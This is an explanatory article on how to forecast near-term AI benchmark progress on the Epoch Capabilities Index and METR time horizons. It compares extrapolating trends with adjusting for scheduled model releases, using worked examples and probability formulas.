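# Forecasting near-term AI progress: extrapolating trends or adjusting for scheduled model releases

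## What are the two ways of forecasting, and what do they forecast?

A short-term forecast of AI progress is an estimate of how well the best AI system will do on some measure at a closing date a few weeks or months away. Developers release new models throughout the year, so a forecaster can use both past scores and news about upcoming models. Trend extrapolation uses only past scores, fitting a curve to them and extending it to the closing date. Release adjustment uses both, with the forecaster changing a forecast to account for what she knows about particular models she expects before that date. No published study seems to have scored the two methods against each other on AI progress, so the case for either rests on less direct evidence.

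On 1 September 2026, for example, someone could have asked what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be on 31 October, sixty days later. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the ECI from many tests, as a single number for a model's general ability. The highest score on 1 September was 162.5, achieved by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June.

A forecaster who extrapolates extends the trend in record scores since September 2024, which Epoch AI finds have risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch's own trend line reaches about 167.5 at the end of October. A forecaster who adjusts for releases considers whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is due to release a new flagship by late October, how likely it is to be released and scored in time, and how far above 162.5 it would score. If no flagship is due, she may stay close to 162.5, and if a strong model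 is days away, she may forecast well above the trend line. She often starts from a trend too, so the two forecasters disagree about whether to adjust it for expected releases.

### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models' scores can be compared. How well it separates models depends on the difficulty of its questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because there are few questions at each level. Models above the test's range all get nearly every question right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one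 to three years. This makes trends in percentage scores hard to extend, because the scores have to level off as they near 100.

The ECI gets round the ceiling by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them, with scores for 264 models. The statistical idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

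expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 more on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to follow one, both over time and as developers use more computing power.

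Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and the scale has no maximum.

Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 169. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, but that moved scores by only about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, so it probably does not explain the whole difference. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about eleven weeks to gain three points, which is longer than the sixty days in the example, so a forecasting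 question has to specify which edition of the scores will settle it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the other measure that forecasters use most, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

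A two-hour horizon does not mean the system works for two hours, or that it can do every job a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so people describe the trend by its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

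These values also change. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it enlarged its set of tasks in January, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The two measures overlap, so a forecast that does well on both has not passed two independent tests. METR's time horizons are among the inputs to the ECI, and when the index launched, Epoch AI noted that five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

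### A record that jumps and a line that climbs

The frontier score is the best score any AI system has reached on a given measure up to a given date. Unless past scores are revised, it changes only when evaluators score a model that beats the record, whereas a trend line rises every day.

Epoch's data show how far the ECI record can diverge from its trend line. Thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The records came 16 to 104 days apart, 53 on average, and each raised the score by 0.3 to 6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) both appeared in July without beating Claude Fable 5. By 27 August the trend line had climbed from 162 to 165, but the record had not changed. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, a gain that takes the trend line a little over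 four months.

Another, subtler mismatch is that Epoch fits its line only to models that set a record on release, so the line estimates the score of a record-setting model released on a given day. The 90% prediction interval is also for the next record-setter, and at the end of October it runs from about 164 to 173.5. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then, the answer to the example question would have been 162.5, which is below the interval.

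People who adjust for releases can point out that progress over sixty days depends almost entirely on whether a strong model arrives, and the trend line contains no information about that. Defenders of the trend line can answer that it already includes the gains of typical releases, so adding a coming model's gain on top counts the same progress twice. The length of the forecast window (the time between making a forecast and checking it) matters a good deal. At the average pace in Epoch's data, about seven record-setting models arrive in a year, so their timing partly evens out, but only about one arrives in sixty days.

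### Three kinds of question

The example is a forecast of the frontier score on a given date. Other forecasts are about whether the frontier will pass a threshold by a date, such as 170 on the ECI by the end of the year. A full set of probabilities for the frontier score on a date also gives the chance of passing any threshold by then. Forecasts of when the frontier will cross a threshold are sensitive to small errors in the score. At 14 points a year, a one-point error shifts the expected crossing by about 26 days. Epoch's September trend line reached 170 in the first days of January 2027, but Claude Fable 5.2 passed it earlier, on 9 November.

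A trend in the overall frontier doesn't predict which model or company will lead. For that, a forecaster can count past winners. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting models in Epoch's data, Google two and Anthropic one, but these counts would have been a poor guide to who led in November. A big release also doesn't always change the leader. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the model entered second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, on the separate index described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

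Questions about which model will lead also need a named index and a rule for ties. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the ECI. Under the new method, Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% chance that Astra was the more capable of the two. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5.5 about two points ahead.

### What a forecaster can know about a coming model

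Sometimes the forecaster knows only a model's likely release date. They then have to estimate both whether the model will be released and how good it will be, with little evidence except the developer's earlier models.

At other times the developer has published some scores, which reduces the second uncertainty. Epoch warns that developers may choose results that make a model look good. A forecaster also still has to estimate what the scores imply for the measure being forecast.

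If a model is already out but has no published score on the measure being forecast, the only remaining delay is the evaluation lag, the time between the model's release and the publication of that score. The lag can be very short for the ECI, since Claude Fable 5.2 had a score within two days. But a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, so a lag is always possible. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. Comparing METR's update log with release dates shows a lag of one day for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro. METR skips some models entirely. A model released well within the forecast window may therefore still have no score when the window closes.

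A release is scheduled if the developer had publicly announced or clearly signalled it by the day the forecast was made. It is unscheduled if the developer had not publicly signalled it by then, and the term also covers a surprise first announcement of results. Later events do not change the label. If a company says in May that a model will come out in July, the release is unscheduled for a forecast made in April and scheduled for one made in June, even if the company later delays or cancels it.

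The rule prevents hindsight from affecting the test. An analyst who counted only the models that arrived on time as scheduled would be testing release adjustment with information no forecaster had. The rule also matters when many models are released close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. A fair test of a forecast made on 8 November would have to establish which of them the companies had signalled by that day.

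### How forecasts are scored

Forecasts of a number are usually scored by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome in either direction. GPT-6 Astra came out during the sixty days of the example and held the record at the end. The trend forecast of 167.5 was 1.5 points above the 166 that Lee reported and 1.5 points below the later figure of 169. Repeating the old record of 162.5 would have missed by 3.5 or 6.5 points. For time horizons, it makes more sense to count the error in doublings, since forecasting two hours when the answer is one is as large a miss as forecasting twenty when it is ten.

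A forecaster who adjusts for a model release minimises her expected absolute error by forecasting her median outcome. Suppose she sees a 40% chance that the record stays at 162.5 and a 60% chance that a new model scores about 168. Her median is 168, while her average is 165.8, a score she hardly expects to see.

The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For a question with several possible leaders, the score is the sum of the squared differences across all of them. Some questions are much easier than others, so two methods' scores are comparable only when both have answered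 the same questions on the same days.

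## How does trend extrapolation produce a forecast?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure, decides which models to include and how far back to look, fits a curve to the models' scores, extends it to the closing date and adds an error range. The calculation is short, and the choices made before it matter more. Changing the fit period, which is the span of past data used to fit the curve, can change a forecast for the following year more than fivefold.

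### Which models, and which years

The models used to fit a trend have to suit the question. A line fitted to every new release estimates how good a typical release will be, and typical releases are often well below the frontier. Epoch AI has ECI scores for twelve models released in July 2026, which range from 145 to 162, and none of them set a record. To estimate frontier trends, Epoch and METR normally use only models that set a record when they were released.

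Small measurement errors can change which models are included in a trend. Epoch's series includes GPT-5 Pro because it scored 150.3, just above GPT-5's 150.0, but the 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Epoch also fits separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, so a forecaster who applied the non-reasoning trend to reasoning models would expect less than half the progress.

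Fitting the trend to a long period provides more data and evens out lucky and unlucky scores, but it assumes that the pace of progress has stayed roughly constant. A short period can capture a recent change of pace but leaves few points to fit. METR's January 2026 update had only eleven record-setting models from 2023 onwards, and fewer from 2024 onwards.

Forecasters can test for a change of pace, though not very reliably. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits two joined straight lines, estimates from the data where they meet, and flags an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. On simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. It also falsely flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations, on average, when the pace had not changed. On the real scores, it found a break in April 2024, with progress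 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the twofold threshold. Someone forecasting sixty days ahead will often not know whether the pace has just changed.

### Choosing the curve

A straight line suits a measure that has no ceiling and has been rising by about the same number of points each year, as the ECI has recently. Its formula is

y(t) = a + b·t,

where t is time in years, a is the level at the start and b is the gain per year. Forecasters usually fit it by least squares, which means picking the a and b that make the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line as small as possible.

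With b at 14, the line rises by 2.3 points in sixty days, but the forecast also depends on the starting point. In the September example, Epoch's fitted line reached about 167.5 at the end of October. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score on its release date in June gives almost the same result, 168.0. Adding sixty days of growth to the record as it stood on 1 September gives only 164.8, because this leaves out growth for the 84 days that had passed without a new record. Using either of the higher figures means assuming that the next record-setting model will make up for that wait.

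An exponential suits a measure that multiplies by a steady factor, such as the time horizon:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of days since then and D is the doubling time in days. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log₂H = log₂H₀ + t/D, so METR fits an ordinary line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. METR also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either.

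Linear growth in capability scores is compatible with exponential growth in METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the horizons with capability scores on its own scale and finds that the horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. A steady yearly gain in C therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year, about 7.6 at the paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year.

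For a score capped at 100%, the usual choice is a logistic curve, which starts flat, climbs and flattens again:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here s is the score as a fraction, m is the date at which it reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 20% to 50% in six months. A straight line gives 80% after six more months and an impossible 110% after twelve, while a logistic curve gives 80% and 94%. A curve fitted to a real test may need a different floor and ceiling, because guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

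This curve follows from the ECI formula if capability rises at a constant rate. Its steepness, k, is then the benchmark's slope times the yearly gain in ECI points. At 14 points a year, the best score would take about eleven months to rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

A logistic curve is hard to fit before growth starts to slow. METR does not fit one to time horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

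### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the frontier horizon on 31 December 2026, 402 days after that release. METR's doubling time for data since 2023 is 130.8 days, so the period contains 402 / 130.8 = 3.07 doublings. Multiplying 320 minutes by 2^3.07 gives about 2,690 minutes, or 45 hours.

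METR also gives doubling times for data since 2019 and since 2024. For each, the table shows the same calculation, a sixty-day forecast, and the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work.

| Data since | Doubling time | Forecast after 60 days | Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.6 hours | 22 hours | July 2028 |
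| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.3 hours | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.5 hours | 124 hours | February 2027 |

Every row uses the same starting model and formula, yet the year-end forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6. The sixty-day forecasts differ by less than a third. The fit period matters much less over a short window because the curves have had little time to separate.

The data alone can't show which row to use, because the choice depends on a judgement about what is causing the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, argues for using the recent data. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and notes that the ECI sped up at around the same time. But it also predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by reward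 for successful answers) and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budget. A forecaster who accepts this would use the fast trend for the next few months and a slower one after that.

### When releases become more frequent

The record rises only when a better model comes out, so a change in how often companies release models can look like a change in the pace of progress. For example, if the underlying technology improves by a steady 12 points a year and a new model comes out every six months, each model raises the record by 6 points, and the record is on average 3 points behind the technology. If models start coming out monthly, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The record gains an extra 2.5 points on average during the switch, although the technology is improving no faster than before.

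Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, and prepared the data in four ways to guard against this problem. The first version used only models that set records. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third carried each record forward day by day until the next one, which produces the steps described above. The fourth drew a straight line between consecutive records and read off a value for each day, so that extra releases along the same path would not look like faster progress. The fourth version works only for the past, since a forecaster can't draw a line to a record that does not exist yet.

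In the study, Epoch compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula or construction |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one straight line, or two with a break that the data select |
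| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Because Epoch had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line in this table means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the exponential means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

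Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how far its predictions were from later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Epoch then dropped individual observations, or blocks of daily values, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

The evidence for acceleration was strong on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, where fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. This may be because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning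 models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, so more frequent releases are unlikely to explain the acceleration.

The study is less helpful for choosing a curve in advance. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split on any one measure, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first ones until September.

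### Attaching an error range

METR calculates its error ranges with a bootstrap: it draws random samples from the existing data and repeats the analysis on each. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it resampled groups of related tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts, 10,000 times. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the sixty-day forecast is 7.3 hours, but it could range from 4 to 17 hours given that interval. Given METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, the forecast would range only from 6.9 to 7.9 hours. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues from such wide intervals that the measure shows the trend over several years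 but not over shorter periods. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was plainly more capable.

How much METR's measurement errors hurt a forecast depends on whether it predicts a model's published score or its actual ability. The errors are highly correlated between models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon. If METR tests the next model on the same tasks, much of the error will carry over into the new score, so a forecast of that score can still be close. This carryover doesn't make a forecast of the model's actual ability any more accurate.

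A forecast that reports only the uncertainty in the slope will look far too confident, because that range is much narrower than the range for the next score. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that the ECI was growing by 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. That interval implies a gain of 2.1 to 3.0 points over sixty days. But individual record-setting models score above and below the trend line, so Epoch's prediction interval for one released at the end of October 2026 was more than nine points wide.

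### What breaks a trend line

A trend line becomes unreliable when the test runs out of hard tasks. All three year-end forecasts in the worked example are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Near that limit, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but it fell to 9 hours when the same analysis counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The estimate fell even though the model's record improved, because the few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 9 and 12 hours equals 54 days of progress, nearly all of a sixty-day window.

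The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored high on a few research engineering tasks. METR considers those scores legitimate and sees the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the result.

Revising the task set can change the measured trend. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. That figure combines new scores for later models with old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not retested.

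Costa (2026) examined this revision in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, as part of an audit of the public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Among the seven models with horizons on both versions, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so no single conversion factor would turn old horizons into new ones. That stretching alone would shorten a 165-day doubling time to about 137 days, which is most of the change that METR reported. But seven models is a small sample, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% stretch reliably.

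The audit also found large gaps in the data. Costa looked at 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (available only through their developers) and 35 open-weight (free to download). METR had measured 26 of the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones. Estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, were missing for 19 of the closed systems, so only seven of the 62 had both a METR measurement and a compute estimate. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks or methods would affect most of the evidence.

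Missing scores are a worse problem for a near-term forecast than missing compute figures. Anyone who predicts capability from computing power needs the compute figures, but a trend against release dates does not, and Costa accepts that such a trend can still be useful. In May 2026, METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. If a model that would have set a record goes untested, the trend loses a point and the published frontier stays where it was. Costa's sample is also hand-picked, so its percentages do not describe AI systems in general. Costa advises forecasters to state with every dated forecast which version of the benchmark it refers to, how old and new versions connect, what data are missing, and how they will check the result.

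### Tasks that AI can barely do

A more basic objection is that some abilities have no trend to extend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks they can't do or do very badly. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, so someone extrapolating from the abilities it lists would have missed the ones that mattered most nine years later.

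Part of the problem is the shape of the logistic curve. When the best score is still close to zero, a straight line through the results may put success decades or even centuries away, but scores on other benchmarks have often risen steeply after a flat start. The ECI does not fully avoid this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

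Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in itself, using the human brain as proof that it can be done with a certain amount of computation and data. He estimates, for instance, that AI developers can already match the brain's computing power and lifetime supply of data on most tasks but lack equally good algorithms. This method gives very rough probabilities over years, such as at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and doesn't help predict an ECI score sixty days ahead. His objection to extrapolation is mainly about forecasts more than a few years out. In a short window, it applies to new benchmarks on which every model still scores near zero, because forecasters have no slope to measure and a single release can start scores rising.

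## How is a forecast adjusted for a release that is known to be coming?

The best score on the closing date will be either today's record or the score of a model that arrives before then. A forecaster who adjusts for releases lists the models she expects, estimates how likely each one is to arrive in time and how well it would score, and allows for models she hasn't heard of. She then works out how high the best of their scores is likely to be. The method needs only standard probability theory, but no one seems to have published a test of it on AI scores, so its accuracy is hard to judge.

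### What the forecaster has to estimate

For each expected model, the forecaster needs to estimate r, the chance that it is released and scored by the closing date. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance of a release before that date and, if it happens, a seven-in-eight chance that the score arrives in time. Then r is 70%. A delay can lower r even if the model still comes out before the closing date, because evaluators have less time to score it.

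The question's rules also affect r. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test. It counts only the scores that the Center for AI Safety reports at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day, so r has to cover both release and scoring. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, on the prediction market Manifold, counts any model released by 31 August and allows two more months for METR's results. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the scores Epoch AI reports as of 31 December, but the person who settles it may also include a 2026 model that Epoch scores later. In the example above, a rule that always left enough time for scoring would raise r from 70% to 80%.

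The forecaster also needs a probability distribution F for each model's score, where F(x) is the chance that the model scores x or less if it arrives in time. The condition matters if developers tend to hold back disappointing models, because the ones that arrive on time will then be better than the average model in development.

F should allow for the model missing the record, because strong models from leading companies often do. Anthropic released seven Opus models between May 2025 and July 2026, and none set an ECI record in the data behind Epoch AI's trend line. Claude Opus 4.6 missed by a tenth of a point. Each of the seven did score higher than the Opus before it, by 1 to 5.5 points and by 3.1 on average. A forecaster who knew only that another Opus was coming could centre F about three points above the latest one's score and make it wide enough to cover gains of 1 to 5.5 points.

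Scores that a developer publishes can narrow F if they help predict the measure in question. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra entered Artificial Analysis's broader index behind Claude Fable 5.2.

For unlisted models, the forecaster estimates their arrival rate λ and the distribution G of their scores. Both have to describe the same group of models. If λ counts only record-setting models, G should cover only their scores, and Epoch's prediction interval is a reasonable guide to those scores. If λ counts every serious release, it will be much higher, and much of G's probability has to lie below the current record. λ also has to exclude the listed models. If a forecaster expects seven record-setters in a year and has listed three of them, λ should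 be about four a year.

### The formula

Let h be the length of the forecast window. For any score x at or above today's record,

P(best ≤ x) = Π[1 − r(1 − F(x))] × exp(−λh(1 − G(x))),

where Π means multiplying together one bracket for each listed model, using that model's own r and F.

A listed model pushes the record above x only if it arrives in time, with probability r, and then scores more than x, with probability 1 − F(x). It does both with probability r(1 − F(x)), so the bracket gives the probability that it does not. The record stays at or below x only if no listed model pushes it above x, so the formula multiplies the brackets.

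The exponential is the chance that no unlisted model beats x. The forecaster expects λh unlisted models during the window, and a share 1 − G(x) of them would beat x, so the expected number that beat x is λh(1 − G(x)). If unlisted models arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number that beat x follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The chance that none does is then e^(−λh(1 − G(x))).

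The formula doesn't apply below today's record, because the record can't normally fall. The ECI record sometimes can, because Epoch re-estimates all the scores together. The table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of how long GPT-4 led the index lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The September data lists them at 161.7 and 162.5, which reverses their order. A forecaster whose question depends on a later edition of the scores should therefore widen her final distribution by about a point in each direction.

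### A sixty-day example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has just set a record of 162 and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Over sixty days the trend adds 2.3 points, which gives a forecast of 164.3. One developer has scheduled a model that would score 166 and has a 70% chance of being released and scored in time. There is a 30% chance that an unlisted model arrives and scores 164. That 30% corresponds to a λh of about 0.36 in the formula, because the chance that no unlisted model arrives is then e^(−0.36), or about 0.70.

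The best score is then 166 with probability 70%, if the scheduled model arrives. It is 164 with probability 9%, if only the unlisted model does, and it stays at 162 with probability 21%. The expected best is

0.70 × 166 + 0.09 × 164 + 0.21 × 162 = 165.0.

If the developer hints at a delay and the chance of an on-time release falls from 70% to 20%, the chance that the record stays at 162 rises to 56%. The expected best falls from 165.0 to 163.3, a drop equal to about 44 days of progress on the trend. If the developer cancels the model, the expected best is 162.6. The trend forecast is 164.3 in all three cases, because the record and its past growth have not changed.

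In this example, the median forecast is 166 when the scheduled model has more than a 50% chance of arriving, 164 when the chance is between 29% and 50%, and 162 when it is lower. A small change in r near 29% or 50% can therefore move the forecast by two points.

The jumps come partly from treating the scores as known exactly. More realistically, the forecaster could give each score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points, centred on 166 for the scheduled model and 164 for the unlisted one. The table shows the formula's results with r at 70% and λh at 0.36.

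| Score x | Scheduled model does not beat x | No unlisted model beats x | Best score is x or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 32% | 74% | 23% |
| 164 | 41% | 84% | 34% |
| 166 | 65% | 94% | 61% |
| 168 | 89% | 99% | 88% |
| 170 | 98% | nearly 100% | 98% |

The expected best barely changes, at 165.1, but the median drops from 166 to about 165.3. The last column also gives the chance that the record passes a threshold, such as 12% for 168. Subtracting one row from another gives the chance that the best score falls within a band, such as 27% for 166 to 168. Manifold's question about the highest ECI score of 2026 uses probabilities in this form, mostly for bands of five points.

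### When one cause delays several models

Multiplying the brackets assumes that the models' arrivals are independent, so a delay to one doesn't change the chance of a delay to another. This is often wrong, especially for models from the same company. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI slowed part of the development of its most advanced models and paused some of their training for two weeks, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and later restored access to both. New regulation or a chip shortage could delay several companies at once.

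Ignoring these links makes the forecaster too confident that something will arrive. Suppose two scheduled models each have a 70% chance of being released and scored within the forecast window. If they are independent, the chance that neither arrives is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But if there is a 20% chance of a problem that stops both, and each has an independent 87.5% chance without it, the chance that neither arrives more than doubles to 21%, even though each model's overall chance is still 70%. If both would score 166 and the record is 162, the expected best score falls from 165.6 to 165.2.

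The remedy is to run the formula once for each scenario, here with and without the shared problem, and average the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. Independence then has to hold only within each scenario, which is a much weaker assumption. The probability of the shared problem is hard to estimate because such events are rare and each has a different cause.

Scores can also be linked. If two upcoming models depend on the same new training technique and it works less well than developers hoped, both will probably score lower than expected. The same remedy works, with a different F for each model in each scenario.

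### Counting the same release twice

Adding the gain from a scheduled model to the trend forecast can produce a forecast higher than any possible outcome. In the invented example, the trend gives 164.3 and the new model would beat the current record by 4 points, so adding the two gives 168.3. But even if the model were certain to arrive, it would score only 166, and that would be the new record.

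Adding the expected gain from a scheduled release to a trend forecast risks double counting, because the trend already includes the gains from typical releases. Epoch's ECI line is based only on models that set a new record. The twelve increases in the record behind that line averaged 2.2 points and came once every 53 days, which is about 15 points a year, close to the fitted slope of 14. The 2.3 points that the trend adds over sixty days are therefore roughly the gain from one ordinary record-setting release, and the scheduled model may well be that release.

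The error is worse when the forecaster starts from a fitted line that is above the record, as Epoch's was by September 2026. The line already includes the scheduled model's ordinary gain and assumes that the record will catch up, so adding a further gain for that model counts both twice.

A schedule should change a trend forecast only where the timing or size of the coming releases is unusual. In the example, the forecaster expects about 1.06 new models in sixty days, listed and unlisted combined, which is close to the usual 1.13 record-setters at one record every 53 days. But the scheduled model's gain of 4 points is nearly twice the average, so the adjusted forecast of 165.0 is above the trend, though by only 0.7 points.

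News that another model is due within two months can therefore add very little to a forecast. OpenAI set ECI records in December 2025 and in February, March and April 2026, at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days. A forecaster who heard in March that the company planned another strong model for late April would have learned that it meant to keep up its recent pace, which was already built into the trend. News that no company had a strong model due before the summer would have been more informative. In the invented example, an empty schedule puts the forecast 1.7 points below the trend.

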